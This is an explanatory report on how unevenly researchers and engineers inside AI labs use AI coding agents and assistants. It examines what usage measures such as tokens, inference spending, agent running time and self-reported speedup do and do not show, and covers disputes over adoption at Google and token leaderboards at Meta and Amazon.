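# Uneven use of AI assistants among researchers and engineers inside AI labs

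## What it means to use AI at work, and how labs measure it

Staff at the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use those models to write code, run experiments, troubleshoot failed training runs and draft documents. Some use them far more than others in the same company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used more than $600 a day of inference (the running of a trained model) in mid-August 2026, while the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The heaviest users may show what the whole company will soon gain, or they may be an unusual group who took up the tools because their work happened to suit them. Any answer depends on what the published figures count. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, each with its own method, so they often count different things.

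### The people and the tools

A frontier lab employs several kinds of staff. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. Research engineers build and debug the code for those experiments. Infrastructure engineers maintain the computer clusters used to train models, and product engineers build the applications that customers see. Labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's internal data, divides model development into engineering and research, though one person may do both in a day.

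OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its median researcher may not be a scientist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes metrics that labs could track, would leave out anyone who builds products on top of existing AI systems, along with business, marketing and legal staff. The same lab would report different medians under the two definitions.

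The tools come in roughly three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. A chat assistant answers questions in a conversation. When chatbots were the main tool at Anthropic, people copied short snippets from them into a text editor. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and can pass parts of a job to other agents.

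There is no sharp line between chat assistants and agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, studied Codex usage inside and outside the company. They found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant.

### Breadth, depth and speedup

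Uptake of a tool has two parts, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of staff who use the tool at all, which economists call the extensive margin. Depth is how much each user uses it, or the intensive margin. Speedup is output per unit of time with AI divided by output per unit of time without it, so 2x means twice as much output in the same time. It is distinct from uptake, since a person can do much of their work through an agent without finishing any sooner.

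Breadth and depth are easy to confuse because a single percentage can reflect either. In the Codex study, for example, Johnston and colleagues counted output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates, for engineers in outside organisations. The average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. Yet Codex produced 88.3% of the group's total tokens.

Both can be true, for example, in a hypothetical team of ten where everyone generates 10,000 tokens a month in chat and three people also use an agent.

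| Engineers | Chat tokens each | Agent tokens each | Agent's share of own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who only chat | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| A light agent user | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| A moderate agent user | 10,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| A heavy agent user | 10,000 | 625,000 | 98.4% |

The average engineer's share is 26.8%, the mean of the ten percentages in the last column. The group's share is 88.3%, because 755,000 of its 855,000 tokens came from the agent. The average weights all engineers equally, while the group's share weights them by their token counts. If the heavy user doubles his agent use, the group's share rises to 93.2% even though no more engineers have started using the tool, and the average barely changes.

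For the real figures, Johnston and colleagues attribute the low average mainly to how few people in these organisations used Codex at all, and the high total to how intensively the adopters used it. The gap is proportionally even wider among legal staff, at 1.9% for the average user and 17.6% for the group.

### What the usage logs record

The simplest measure is the number of active users, which shows how widely a tool is used. In the Codex study, one use in 28 days makes a person active, so somebody who tried the agent once counts the same as somebody who runs five at a time. The measure reveals few differences inside a lab, since almost all active OpenAI workers use Codex every week. That share covers only people who used Codex or ChatGPT in the period. It excludes employees who used neither, or who worked only with another company's model, so near-universal use on this measure can still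 leave a few people who don't use AI at all. In the study, Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread.

Output tokens come closer to measuring depth of use. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI worker's count rose at least tenfold in every job function, according to the same study. Part of that rise reflects the move from chat to agents, which generate a lot of text for each request as they plan, test and retry. Failed attempts also add to the count. A lab can also log more tokens for identical work when it moves its staff to a new model. Anthropic warned users of Claude Opus 4.7 that the new version splits the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens, and that it produces more output at higher effort settings because it thinks for longer.

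Inference cost, the measure behind OpenAI's $600 figure, weights tokens by the price of the model that produced them. A day spent using an expensive model counts for more than a day using a cheap one, which is sensible if price follows capability. OpenAI values this use at the API prices it charges outside developers, not at its own cost of running the models. A price cut would therefore lower the figure even if nobody changed how they worked. A high figure also doesn't show that anyone judged the work to be worth the money, because OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff can use the models. OpenAI says its agent metrics cover most usage, but not all of it.

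Agent running time is useful because it can easily be compared with human hours. Johnston and colleagues add up the time an agent is active on each request, including pauses of up to 30 minutes. They discard longer gaps because the agent is usually waiting for its user. They count agents running at the same time in full, so one person can log more than 24 hours in a day. The median OpenAI employee's total on 11 June 2026 was 2.5 hours. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation as a whole was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday.

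eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly notes that the ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace, so it doesn't mean each researcher has gained three colleagues. An hour of agent time may contain a day's worth of human work or an hour of failed attempts, and a slower model takes more hours to produce the same result. The ratio is also a pooled figure, like the 88.3%, so a few people running many agents can account for much of it.

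### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's statistic is probably the best known of this kind. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers this conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes automatically generated code that no human typed either. Its leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The difference matters for understanding researchers' use of AI because much research code consists of throwaway scripts that never reach production, so the 80% figure excludes them.

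The figure does not measure what share of engineers work this way, because it pools everyone's lines of code, as the Codex total pools tokens. Claude's share would be 80% if each of a hundred engineers let it write four-fifths of their code. It would also be 80% if eighty of them wrote everything by hand, while the other twenty left all their code to Claude and each merged sixteen times as many lines as a colleague who wrote by hand. The second case is extreme, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that its engineers are so divided, but the percentage alone is not enough to rule it out.

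A second Anthropic figure also leaves open whether the change extends across the whole staff. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but elsewhere in the same account it attributes the eightfold rise to engineers "on average". A few very prolific people can raise a mean as easily as a pooled share. A median, or better the full distribution, would show whether the rise was widespread.

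Lines of code are a poor measure of work. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and code volume is an even worse measure of research progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has instead estimated the hours of work in OpenAI's public Codex repository. It asks three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change, then adds up the estimates for each contributor on each day. The total exceeds 24 hours on a small but growing fraction of these contributor-days. This approach measures individual contributors, which a company-wide share of lines cannot do, but it relies on the models' estimates and covers only one repository.

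### What staff report

Surveys cover work that leaves no usable log, and they are cheap to run. One common question is what share of their work people do with AI, but the answer depends on whether they count tasks or time. An engineer might once have spent four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and now spend half an hour directing an agent that writes the same code. Half of her old job goes through AI, but if the rest of her day is unchanged, directing the agent takes half an hour of a four-and-a-half-hour day, or about 11% of her time. She could honestly give either answer, and the gap between them grows as the tool improves. Chan and colleagues note that people may also stop thinking of a fully automated task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. They suggest software that logs how researchers spend their time, with separate categories for directing AI and reviewing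 its output. Such software would miss mental effort and thinking done away from the screen, and staff might reasonably object to it.

Labs can also carry out their surveys poorly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and studies their effect on software developers, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative, and recommended a bigger sample and finer answer options for its surveys of internal model use (METR, 2026).

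Self-reported speedup is the measure closest to what most readers want to know, but it is the hardest to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

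The 4x figure first appeared in the model's documentation, with almost no detail about the question asked. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that "productivity" could mean several very different things. AI could be as valuable as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It could be as valuable as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less. Or it could mean only that last week's particular tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the first and most demanding meaning was about 1.55x. It also saw no good way to convert the fraction of lines that AI writes into any of these measures. Anthropic's later account helps by narrowing the question to output on projects that people would have worked on regardless, but the answers still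 depend on memory and imagination.

Estimates of how much AI helps depend on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big labs. Respondents gave a median of 3x when asked how much faster AI made their tasks, but medians between 1.4x and 2x when asked in three different ways how much more value they produced. METR had expected a gap of this kind because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needed one.

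People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. That study had only 16 participants, and the tools have changed a lot since, so the size of the error today is unknown. It still seems reasonable to guess that people overestimate the effect, because METR's own staff, who know the result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the 2026 survey. That survey's sample also has problems, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

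Usage logs can partly replace people's memories as a way to measure how much time AI saves. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on each person's real gain, partly because transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to give to the agent. In METR's example, a researcher works four hours with the agent at 4x and spends four hours in meetings at 1x. She does 20 hours' worth of pre-AI work in eight hours, an overall gain of 2.5x. But if coding took up half of her day before she had the agent, and she writes no more code now than she did then, the same 4x lets her finish eight hours of work in five, a gain of 1.6x.

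A randomised experiment, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on a given task, should resolve these disputes, but it is becoming hard to run. In its later experiment, METR (2026) paid developers $50 an hour, and a growing share still did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound.

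## How unequal use is, and what the heaviest users do differently

Most of the evidence on how AI use differs between colleagues at the same lab comes from two company studies. Anthropic asked its staff about their work, and OpenAI counted what its staff did in Codex.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions. Sixty-eight of the people surveyed volunteered through a notice on the company's Slack channels. To reach a wider range of staff, the research team also messaged 207 people in 20 teams, and 64 of them replied. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. Anthropic thinks people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to answer.

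The survey answers were not anonymous. The first item on the study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name, and an employee might hesitate to tell her employer that its main product doesn't help her. The results are also more than a year old. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were Anthropic's best models at the time, so the survey is a better guide to how staff differed from one another than to how much they use AI now. The transcripts don't depend on employees' candour, but Anthropic grouped them by task and team, which hides the differences between individuals.

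The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues compares OpenAI's own workers with outside organisations and with people on personal accounts. It uses logs, so it doesn't depend on volunteers or their memory, and automated classifiers sort the requests without a researcher reading them. But OpenAI paid all the authors, and the company has a commercial interest in showing how much its own staff use Codex. The running-time figures exclude anyone who didn't use Codex that day and any agents started in batches from a script. Including the non-users would lower the median, and including the scripted agents would probably raise the highest figures, so the real spread may be wider than the study reports.

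### How wide the spread is

On an average day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran agents for 2.5 hours, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran them for a combined 71 hours or so. That is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock, or nine working an eight-hour day.

Spending is also uneven. In mid-August, the 90th-percentile user in OpenAI's research organisation spent about 12 times as much on inference as the median researcher. The table shows these figures alongside the closest equivalent from Anthropic's survey.

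| Measure | Group | Typical user | Heavy user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running time per day, June 2026 | OpenAI employees who used Codex that day | 2.5 hours (median) | About 71 hours (99th percentile) | About 28 |
| Inference cost per day, August 2026 | OpenAI's research organisation | Over $600 (median) | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | About 12 |
| Self-reported output compared with working without Claude, August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | 1.5x (mean) | Over 2x (top 14%) | Over 1.3 |

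These ratios are not comparable. The 99th percentile lies further out than the 90th in any distribution, so the first two rows don't show that running time is more unequal than spending, or that use became more equal between June and August. The running-time figures cover lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. Spending, unlike running time, also varies with the price of the model.

The two spending figures alone show that a minority of researchers accounts for much of the use. In a group of 100 researchers matching those figures, the ten heaviest users would spend at least $7,000 a day each, or $70,000 in total. The fifty lightest would spend at most about $600 each, or $30,000 in total. The top tenth would therefore spend more than twice as much as the bottom half combined. If spending follows a log-normal curve, as skewed quantities such as income often do, the top tenth accounts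 for roughly three-quarters of the total. Real spending may not follow that curve, but probably few of the organisation's researchers are near its average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

Anthropic's figures differ from the others because they concern results. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done on average. Fourteen percent, or about 18 people, said they got more than twice as much done. Anthropic calls this group its "power users", but it chose them by the gain they reported, not by how much they used Claude, so the label isn't evidence that heavy use leads to large gains.

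The survey also can't show how large the biggest gains were. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, and the highest band was "more than 100%", so someone who produced slightly over twice as much gave the same answer as someone who produced six times as much. Suppose the 14% in that band each gained 110%. The other respondents must then have gained about 40% on average for the overall average to be 50%. If the 14% had instead gained 300%, the overall average would have been about 77%. The gains of 18 people could therefore raise the headline figure by about half.

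However, some people reported that tasks took longer with Claude. When Anthropic asked how Claude changed the time they spent on each kind of task, the answers clustered at both extremes. Those who spent more time mostly said they had to debug and clean up Claude's code, or work to understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned, or tested their work more thoroughly, so the extra time was not always wasted.

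### How heavy users work

A coding agent can work alone for minutes or hours, so its user can ask one agent to fix a bug, start another on a data analysis, and come back to each when it finishes or gets stuck. Her attention limits how many she can run at once. If each agent needs ten minutes of instructions and checking and then works alone for fifty minutes, she can keep six busy. If a better model can work alone for 110 minutes, she can keep twelve busy with the same effort, ignoring the cost of switching between them. Small differences in how long people trust an agent to work unsupervised can therefore become large differences in total running time.

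OpenAI staff who use Codex commonly run more than one agent at once. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of them peaked at five or more simultaneous agents, 60.7% peaked at two to four, and 10.7% never ran two at once. Among users in outside organisations, 67.4% never ran two at once, and most of the rest never went beyond two. Johnston and colleagues counted any overlap longer than 30 seconds and took each person's highest number for the week, so the 28.6% can include people who ran five agents only briefly as well as those who do so routinely.

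OpenAI says that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's charts as showing that the typical researcher had reached four by mid-August. The measure counts each researcher's daily peak and includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its own task. A researcher can therefore reach four by starting a single agent that starts three more, which makes the measure a less reliable guide to how many separate jobs she is supervising.

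One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude in parallel on the same problem, rather than on separate jobs, with each copy trying a different approach. The researcher compared this to "having a million horses", and the usual idea of a capable model to a faster car. Most attempts may fail, which is acceptable if one works and the others cost little. But the logs then record many hours of agent time for one useful result.

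Heavy users also hand over longer tasks, according to Johnston and colleagues, although their most detailed evidence on task length comes from outside OpenAI. They used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of personal accounts. The share of these users who made at least one request in a month that was estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The estimates are for the work users requested, whether or not the agent completed it.

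Long tasks still need supervision. Among OpenAI's researchers, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A person with several long tasks under way must therefore keep returning to them. One respondent at Anthropic estimated that at least 70% of their job was now reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

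Users can save instructions for a recurring task in what Codex calls a skill, so they don't have to explain the task to an agent each time. A skill is a folder of written directions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an agent can load when needed. A research team might write one for its standard way of analysing an experiment or plotting the results. Colleagues can share skills, so a method that one heavy user works out can spread to people who would never have developed it.

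In the week to 11 June, 96.2% of OpenAI's active Codex users used at least one skill, compared with 30.4% in outside organisations and 25.7% on personal accounts. Skill use therefore helps explain how OpenAI differs from other companies, but it hardly distinguishes heavy users inside OpenAI from their colleagues. The 96.2% also counts the use of skills that come with Codex, such as one for generating images. Writing a skill takes more thought than using a preinstalled one, and would probably distinguish heavy users more clearly.

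### Whether the gap is closing

Between 7 April and 11 June, the difference in daily running time between OpenAI's heaviest users and its median employee grew, but the ratio appears to have fallen. Running time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88%, from about 38 hours a day. Johnston and colleagues say that the top of the distribution gained the most hours, but that lower percentiles grew faster in proportion. If those lower percentiles include the median, the median employee had less than about 1.3 hours of running time a day in April. In that case, the difference between the median and the 99th percentile grew from roughly 37 hours to 68, while the ratio between them fell to about 28.

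A large percentage increase is easier to reach when use starts low. An employee who goes from ten to thirty minutes of agent time a day has tripled her use, but she may have handed over only one more small job. The absolute gap is therefore a better guide to who accounts for the lab's total use. Growth rates are more useful for judging whether ordinary staff are moving in the same direction as the heaviest users, and by that measure they are.

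Median spending among OpenAI's researchers has grown even faster. By Tunguz's reading, it was $14 a day in late March, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, read OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 in June, little change into July and then a climb to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, and the new model cost more per token, part of the increase reflects its price rather than additional work.

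A rising median narrows the proportional gap only if spending at the 90th percentile rises more slowly. If the ratio between the two was the same in late March as it is now, the 90th percentile was about $160 a day then. The gap has narrowed if the actual figure was higher, and widened if it was lower.

Heavy use has become much heavier. In March, The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, described a Claude Code user who had run up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month, or about $5,000 a day. By mid-August, a tenth of the people in OpenAI's research organisation were each using more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A fixed cut-off for a "heavy user" would soon have included many people whose use was no longer unusual among their colleagues.

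### Whether heavy use means high output

Tokens, dollars and hours of running time measure only what goes into the work. To tell whether heavy users accomplish more, a lab would have to compare what people produced at different levels of use.

In Anthropic's survey, respondents who used Claude for more of their work also tended to report larger gains, and Anthropic calls the correlation strong. But respondents estimated both their use and their gains, so enthusiasts could have overstated both. The correlation would also appear if people who already gained more from Claude chose to use it more. In that case, pushing their colleagues to use it as heavily might achieve little.

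The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as Codex use was rising. This measure compares months rather than heavy and light users, so it too leaves open whether heavy users produce more. OpenAI notes that the computing power available for experiments also grew a great deal.

Time-saving estimates from transcripts do compare individuals, but they may overstate how much time specialists save. The AI model that METR used estimated the time an experienced software engineer would need. People usually work on what they know best, so they would often have finished sooner than a generic engineer. Someone who fixes the same data pipeline every week may appear to save three hours when the job would have taken her only one. METR checked the model's estimates against just 34 known cases.

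Some executives nevertheless treat heavy use as a sign of high output. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". This example is weak evidence because Bosworth chose an engineer he already considered his best and gave no method for the estimate. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that generate the tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year. That is about $1,000 per working day, more than the median OpenAI researcher spends and a seventh of what the 90th-percentile user spends. Huang didn't explain why half of an engineer's salary was the right amount.

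Token leaderboards at large technology companies show how use can rise without useful output. The best-documented case is at Meta, which develops AI models but is a much larger business with many other kinds of staff. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), which draws on earlier reporting by The Information, describes a ranking that one employee built from internal data. The dashboard tracked more than 85,000 employees and displayed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in total, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average.

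Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. Once people compete on a measure, it becomes a less reliable guide to what it was supposed to represent, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Token counts are especially easy to inflate because an agent can run all night without anyone deciding that the work is worth doing. Munis calculated that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The real cost may have been much lower, since agents often reread the same files and providers usually discount text that a model has recently processed.

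The dashboard went offline two days after the news broke. Its closing notice attributed the shutdown to the sharing of its data outside the company, and Meta said the employee had removed it by choice. But Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, later reported that Meta and Amazon dropped their internal tracking because employees had used agents for pointless tasks.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which drew partly on the Financial Times. Employees described using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary work and raise their token counts. Amazon said the numbers played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them anyway.

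A leaderboard rewards heavy users for using AI more, while a weekly participation target encourages light users to use it just enough to count. A company with both can report nearly universal use and some very high individual totals, even if the amount of useful work done with AI has barely changed.

OpenAI also has a leaderboard, and its top user processed 210 billion tokens in one week of March. Competition could have inflated that record, since OpenAI does not limit its staff's use. It is less likely to explain the company's median of $600 and 90th percentile of $7,000. If five researchers ran agents all night to win, they would raise the lab's total but barely change either figure. Only a broader pressure to use more AI, felt by ordinary staff too, could substantially inflate them.

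Outside the labs, the cost of AI has made companies less tolerant of high use for its own sake. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. The following month, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press report, described costs rising at many workplaces without a similar rise in productivity. A lab that runs its own models doesn't pay the retail price, so it can let staff experiment for longer before expecting results. Amazon still expects AI to be central to software engineering, but it tells staff in its engineering guidelines of 27 October that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

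## Differences between teams and departments

Departments can differ in how much they use AI and what they use it for. OpenAI has published figures by department on both, while Anthropic's breakdown by team covers only the types of tasks. Google has published neither. In April 2026, its staff argued publicly with a former employee about how much its engineers had adopted coding agents.

### How much each department uses AI

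AI use at OpenAI has grown far more among researchers than among lawyers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the Codex study, reports that from November 2025 to June 2026 the median active user's combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

These multiples show only how much each department's token count has grown since 1 November 2025. Johnston and colleagues set every count to 1 on that date and did not publish the underlying numbers. Customer support's count grew faster than engineering's, but its staff may still generate far fewer tokens than engineers do. Engineers had also taken up agents before most other staff, so their November count already included substantial agent use.

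The median researcher's use grew 56-fold from November to June and the median lawyer's 13-fold, so the ratio between them grew about 4.3-fold, whatever the starting numbers were. For example, if the lawyer generated 10,000 tokens a month in November and the researcher 20,000, by June the lawyer would generate 130,000 and the researcher 1.12 million, which is 8.6 times as much instead of twice as much. The ratio of researchers' use to engineers' use roughly doubled.

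Departments also switched from chat to agents at different times. When OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, it ran only from a command line, a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. Through August, the average OpenAI worker generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex. By December, the average engineer generated more than half of theirs with it. In legal and recruiting, the share was still close to zero in January 2026. It rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, and the average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their tokens with Codex.

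These are averages per person, so a few enthusiasts could not have produced them alone. No share can exceed 100%, so an average above 50% means that more than half of active engineers were using Codex by then. A high share can still mean little use, since a lawyer who has moved all her AI work to an agent may give it only one contract a week. Departments can therefore adopt the same tool while the gap in how much they use it keeps growing, and OpenAI's token counts suggest that this happened between research and legal.

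Outside organisations are at an earlier stage, and technical staff are again ahead. The average data or analytics specialist there generates 15.2% of their tokens with Codex, less than the average engineer but far more than the average lawyer.

### What teams use AI for

To compare teams, Anthropic assigned each Claude Code transcript from August 2025 to one main coding task. The table lists the tasks Anthropic considered typical of particular teams. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves. Alignment researchers study how to make models act as people intend. Front-end development means building the parts of a program that people see on screen.

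| Team | Task | Share of the team's Claude Code use | What the work often was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Building new features | 54.6% | Running extra experiments |
| Security | Understanding code | 48.9% | Checking the security implications of parts of the codebase |
| Alignment and safety | Front-end development | 7.5% | Building data displays |
| Post-training | Front-end development | 7.4% | Building data displays |
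| Non-technical staff | Debugging | 51.5% | Fixing network problems and trouble with Git, which tracks changes to code |

These figures are shares of each team's use, not amounts. The table would look the same if the sample had 2,000 transcripts from pre-training and 200 from security, but the pre-training team would have built features in about 1,090 sessions while the security team studied code in about 98. The table also doesn't show which team relies on Claude most. Front-end work made up a larger share of sessions for alignment and safety staff than for any other team, but that share was still less than a tenth.

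The task labels can also mislead. In pre-training, much of the work labeled "building new features" was research rather than product development. For non-technical staff, "debugging" often meant getting their own tools to work.

Some teams, such as infrastructure, used Claude mainly for their own specialism. Others used it for work outside their specialism. Researchers, for example, built data displays that they might otherwise have asked an engineer for or done without. Anthropic concludes that everyone is becoming more "full-stack", meaning able to work on any part of a software system. The team breakdown is weak evidence of this change because it covers only one month. The interviews support the claim better. One engineer who normally works on the back end of programs, which users don't see, described building a complex interface with Claude and said they could not have done it alone.

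OpenAI found something similar among its business staff. More than a quarter of the work they did with Codex was engineering or coding, such as automating a process or converting data between formats. This figure is a share of their pooled output tokens, and coding may take more tokens than drafting a memo, so engineering and coding could make up a smaller share of their tasks. Engineering and coding was the largest category in data science and research, while general office work was the largest in finance, marketing and operations.

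Even within engineering, jobs vary a lot. An OpenAI guide written when Codex was still a research preview collected examples from the company's technical teams. A reliability engineer on call pastes in an error report and asks where the login code is. A front-end engineer sets Codex to write tests overnight for code that has few. An infrastructure engineer has it look for slow, repeated calls to a database. The reliability engineer needs an answer within minutes, while the front-end engineer can let Codex run all night, so their logged hours could differ widely even if both found Codex equally useful.

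### The dispute over Google

On 13 April 2026 Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Google for about 13 years, posted about a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years. According to the post, which Willison (2026) quotes, at most companies in the industry about 20% of engineers are heavy users of agents, 20% refuse AI outright, and 60% still use a chat tool or Cursor, an AI code editor. Yegge wrote that Google had this pattern too, and that its uptake looked the same as that of the tractor company John Deere.

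The evidence for this was thin. Yegge named no survey or internal data, and his round numbers look like an impression rather than a count. In a talk on IT Revolution's site, apparently also by Yegge, the speaker credits the Google half of the comparison to his friend and the John Deere half to someone called Amy, so both halves were second-hand.

Google staff replied within a day, and VentureBeat collected their replies in *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim*. Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait". Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, wrote that more than 40,000 Google software engineers used agentic coding every week. He added that staff could also use Anthropic's models through Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI. Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer, said that everyone she worked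 with used Antigravity, the company's coding tool, "like every second of the day". Paige Bailey, an engineering lead at DeepMind, said teams had agents running around the clock.

Yegge answered that the real test was how many tokens engineers used and whether agents had replaced their older habits. He offered to retract his criticism if Google could show that its engineers met that standard. On 20 April he wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had since contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed his account. He also alleged a gap between DeepMind and the rest of Google, with DeepMind engineers relying on Claude every day, according to his informants. Particle News' *Google's AI tool divide exposes tensions as leaders reject lag claim* described that claim as unverified.

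None of these accounts represents Google's engineers as a whole. People who write to a critic are likely to agree with him. Dogan described her own colleagues at a company that sells coding tools, and the executives had that company's reputation to defend. If use varies a lot from team to team, Dogan and Yegge's friend could both have accurately described what they saw.

Part of Yegge's story has better support. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that some DeepMind employees had recently received access to Claude for coding. Most Google employees could use only the company's own tools, built on its Gemini models. This appears to conflict with Osmani's remark about Vertex, unless he meant a narrower kind of access. The article does not show how much either group used AI.

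Osmani's figure of 40,000 weekly users is too high for Yegge's claim to mean that only 20% of Google's engineers used agents at all, since Google would then need to have 200,000 software engineers, which is implausibly many. But Yegge was describing people who had rebuilt their work around agents, and a weekly count normally includes anyone who used one even once that week.

Two hypothetical companies each have 50,000 engineers, 40,000 of whom use an agent every week, so weekly use is 80% at both. At the first company, all 40,000 run agents for five hours a day, five days a week, for a weekly total of a million hours. At the second, 10,000 do so, while the other 30,000 ask an agent for one ten-minute fix on Friday, and the total is about 255,000 hours. The second company also fits Yegge's split exactly, with 20% heavy users, 60% who barely use agents and 20% who don't use them at all.

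OpenAI is a real example of the same problem, with nearly universal weekly use of Codex and very unequal running times.

Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) noted that Google's finance chief had said in February that the company used AI for about half of its code. Like Anthropic's 80%, this is a pooled share and doesn't show how use varies among engineers. Dogan was right that tokens don't measure productivity, but Yegge's claim was about how deeply engineers had taken up agents, and tokens are a better measure of that than a weekly headcount. To settle the question, Google would have to publish the distribution of agent use across all its engineers, including those who use none, with DeepMind shown separately.

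Later in April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described growing concern inside Google, particularly at DeepMind, about the company's position in coding tools. Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic’s Claude Code amid internal challenges*, which summarised the Bloomberg report, said many employees were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. This doesn't confirm Yegge's 20%, because people who struggle with a tool are not necessarily refusing it. A Google spokesperson said the company had seen "tremendous adoption" of its internal tools.

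### Why teams differ

Access to different models is the best-documented difference between teams at Google. Some engineers told Business Insider that Claude worked better for coding than the internal options, and those who couldn't use it were frustrated. When staff raised the unequal access internally, one proposal was to remove Claude for everyone. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) repeats the report that several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave over this proposal. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that these engineers considered Claude more than slightly better than Gemini.

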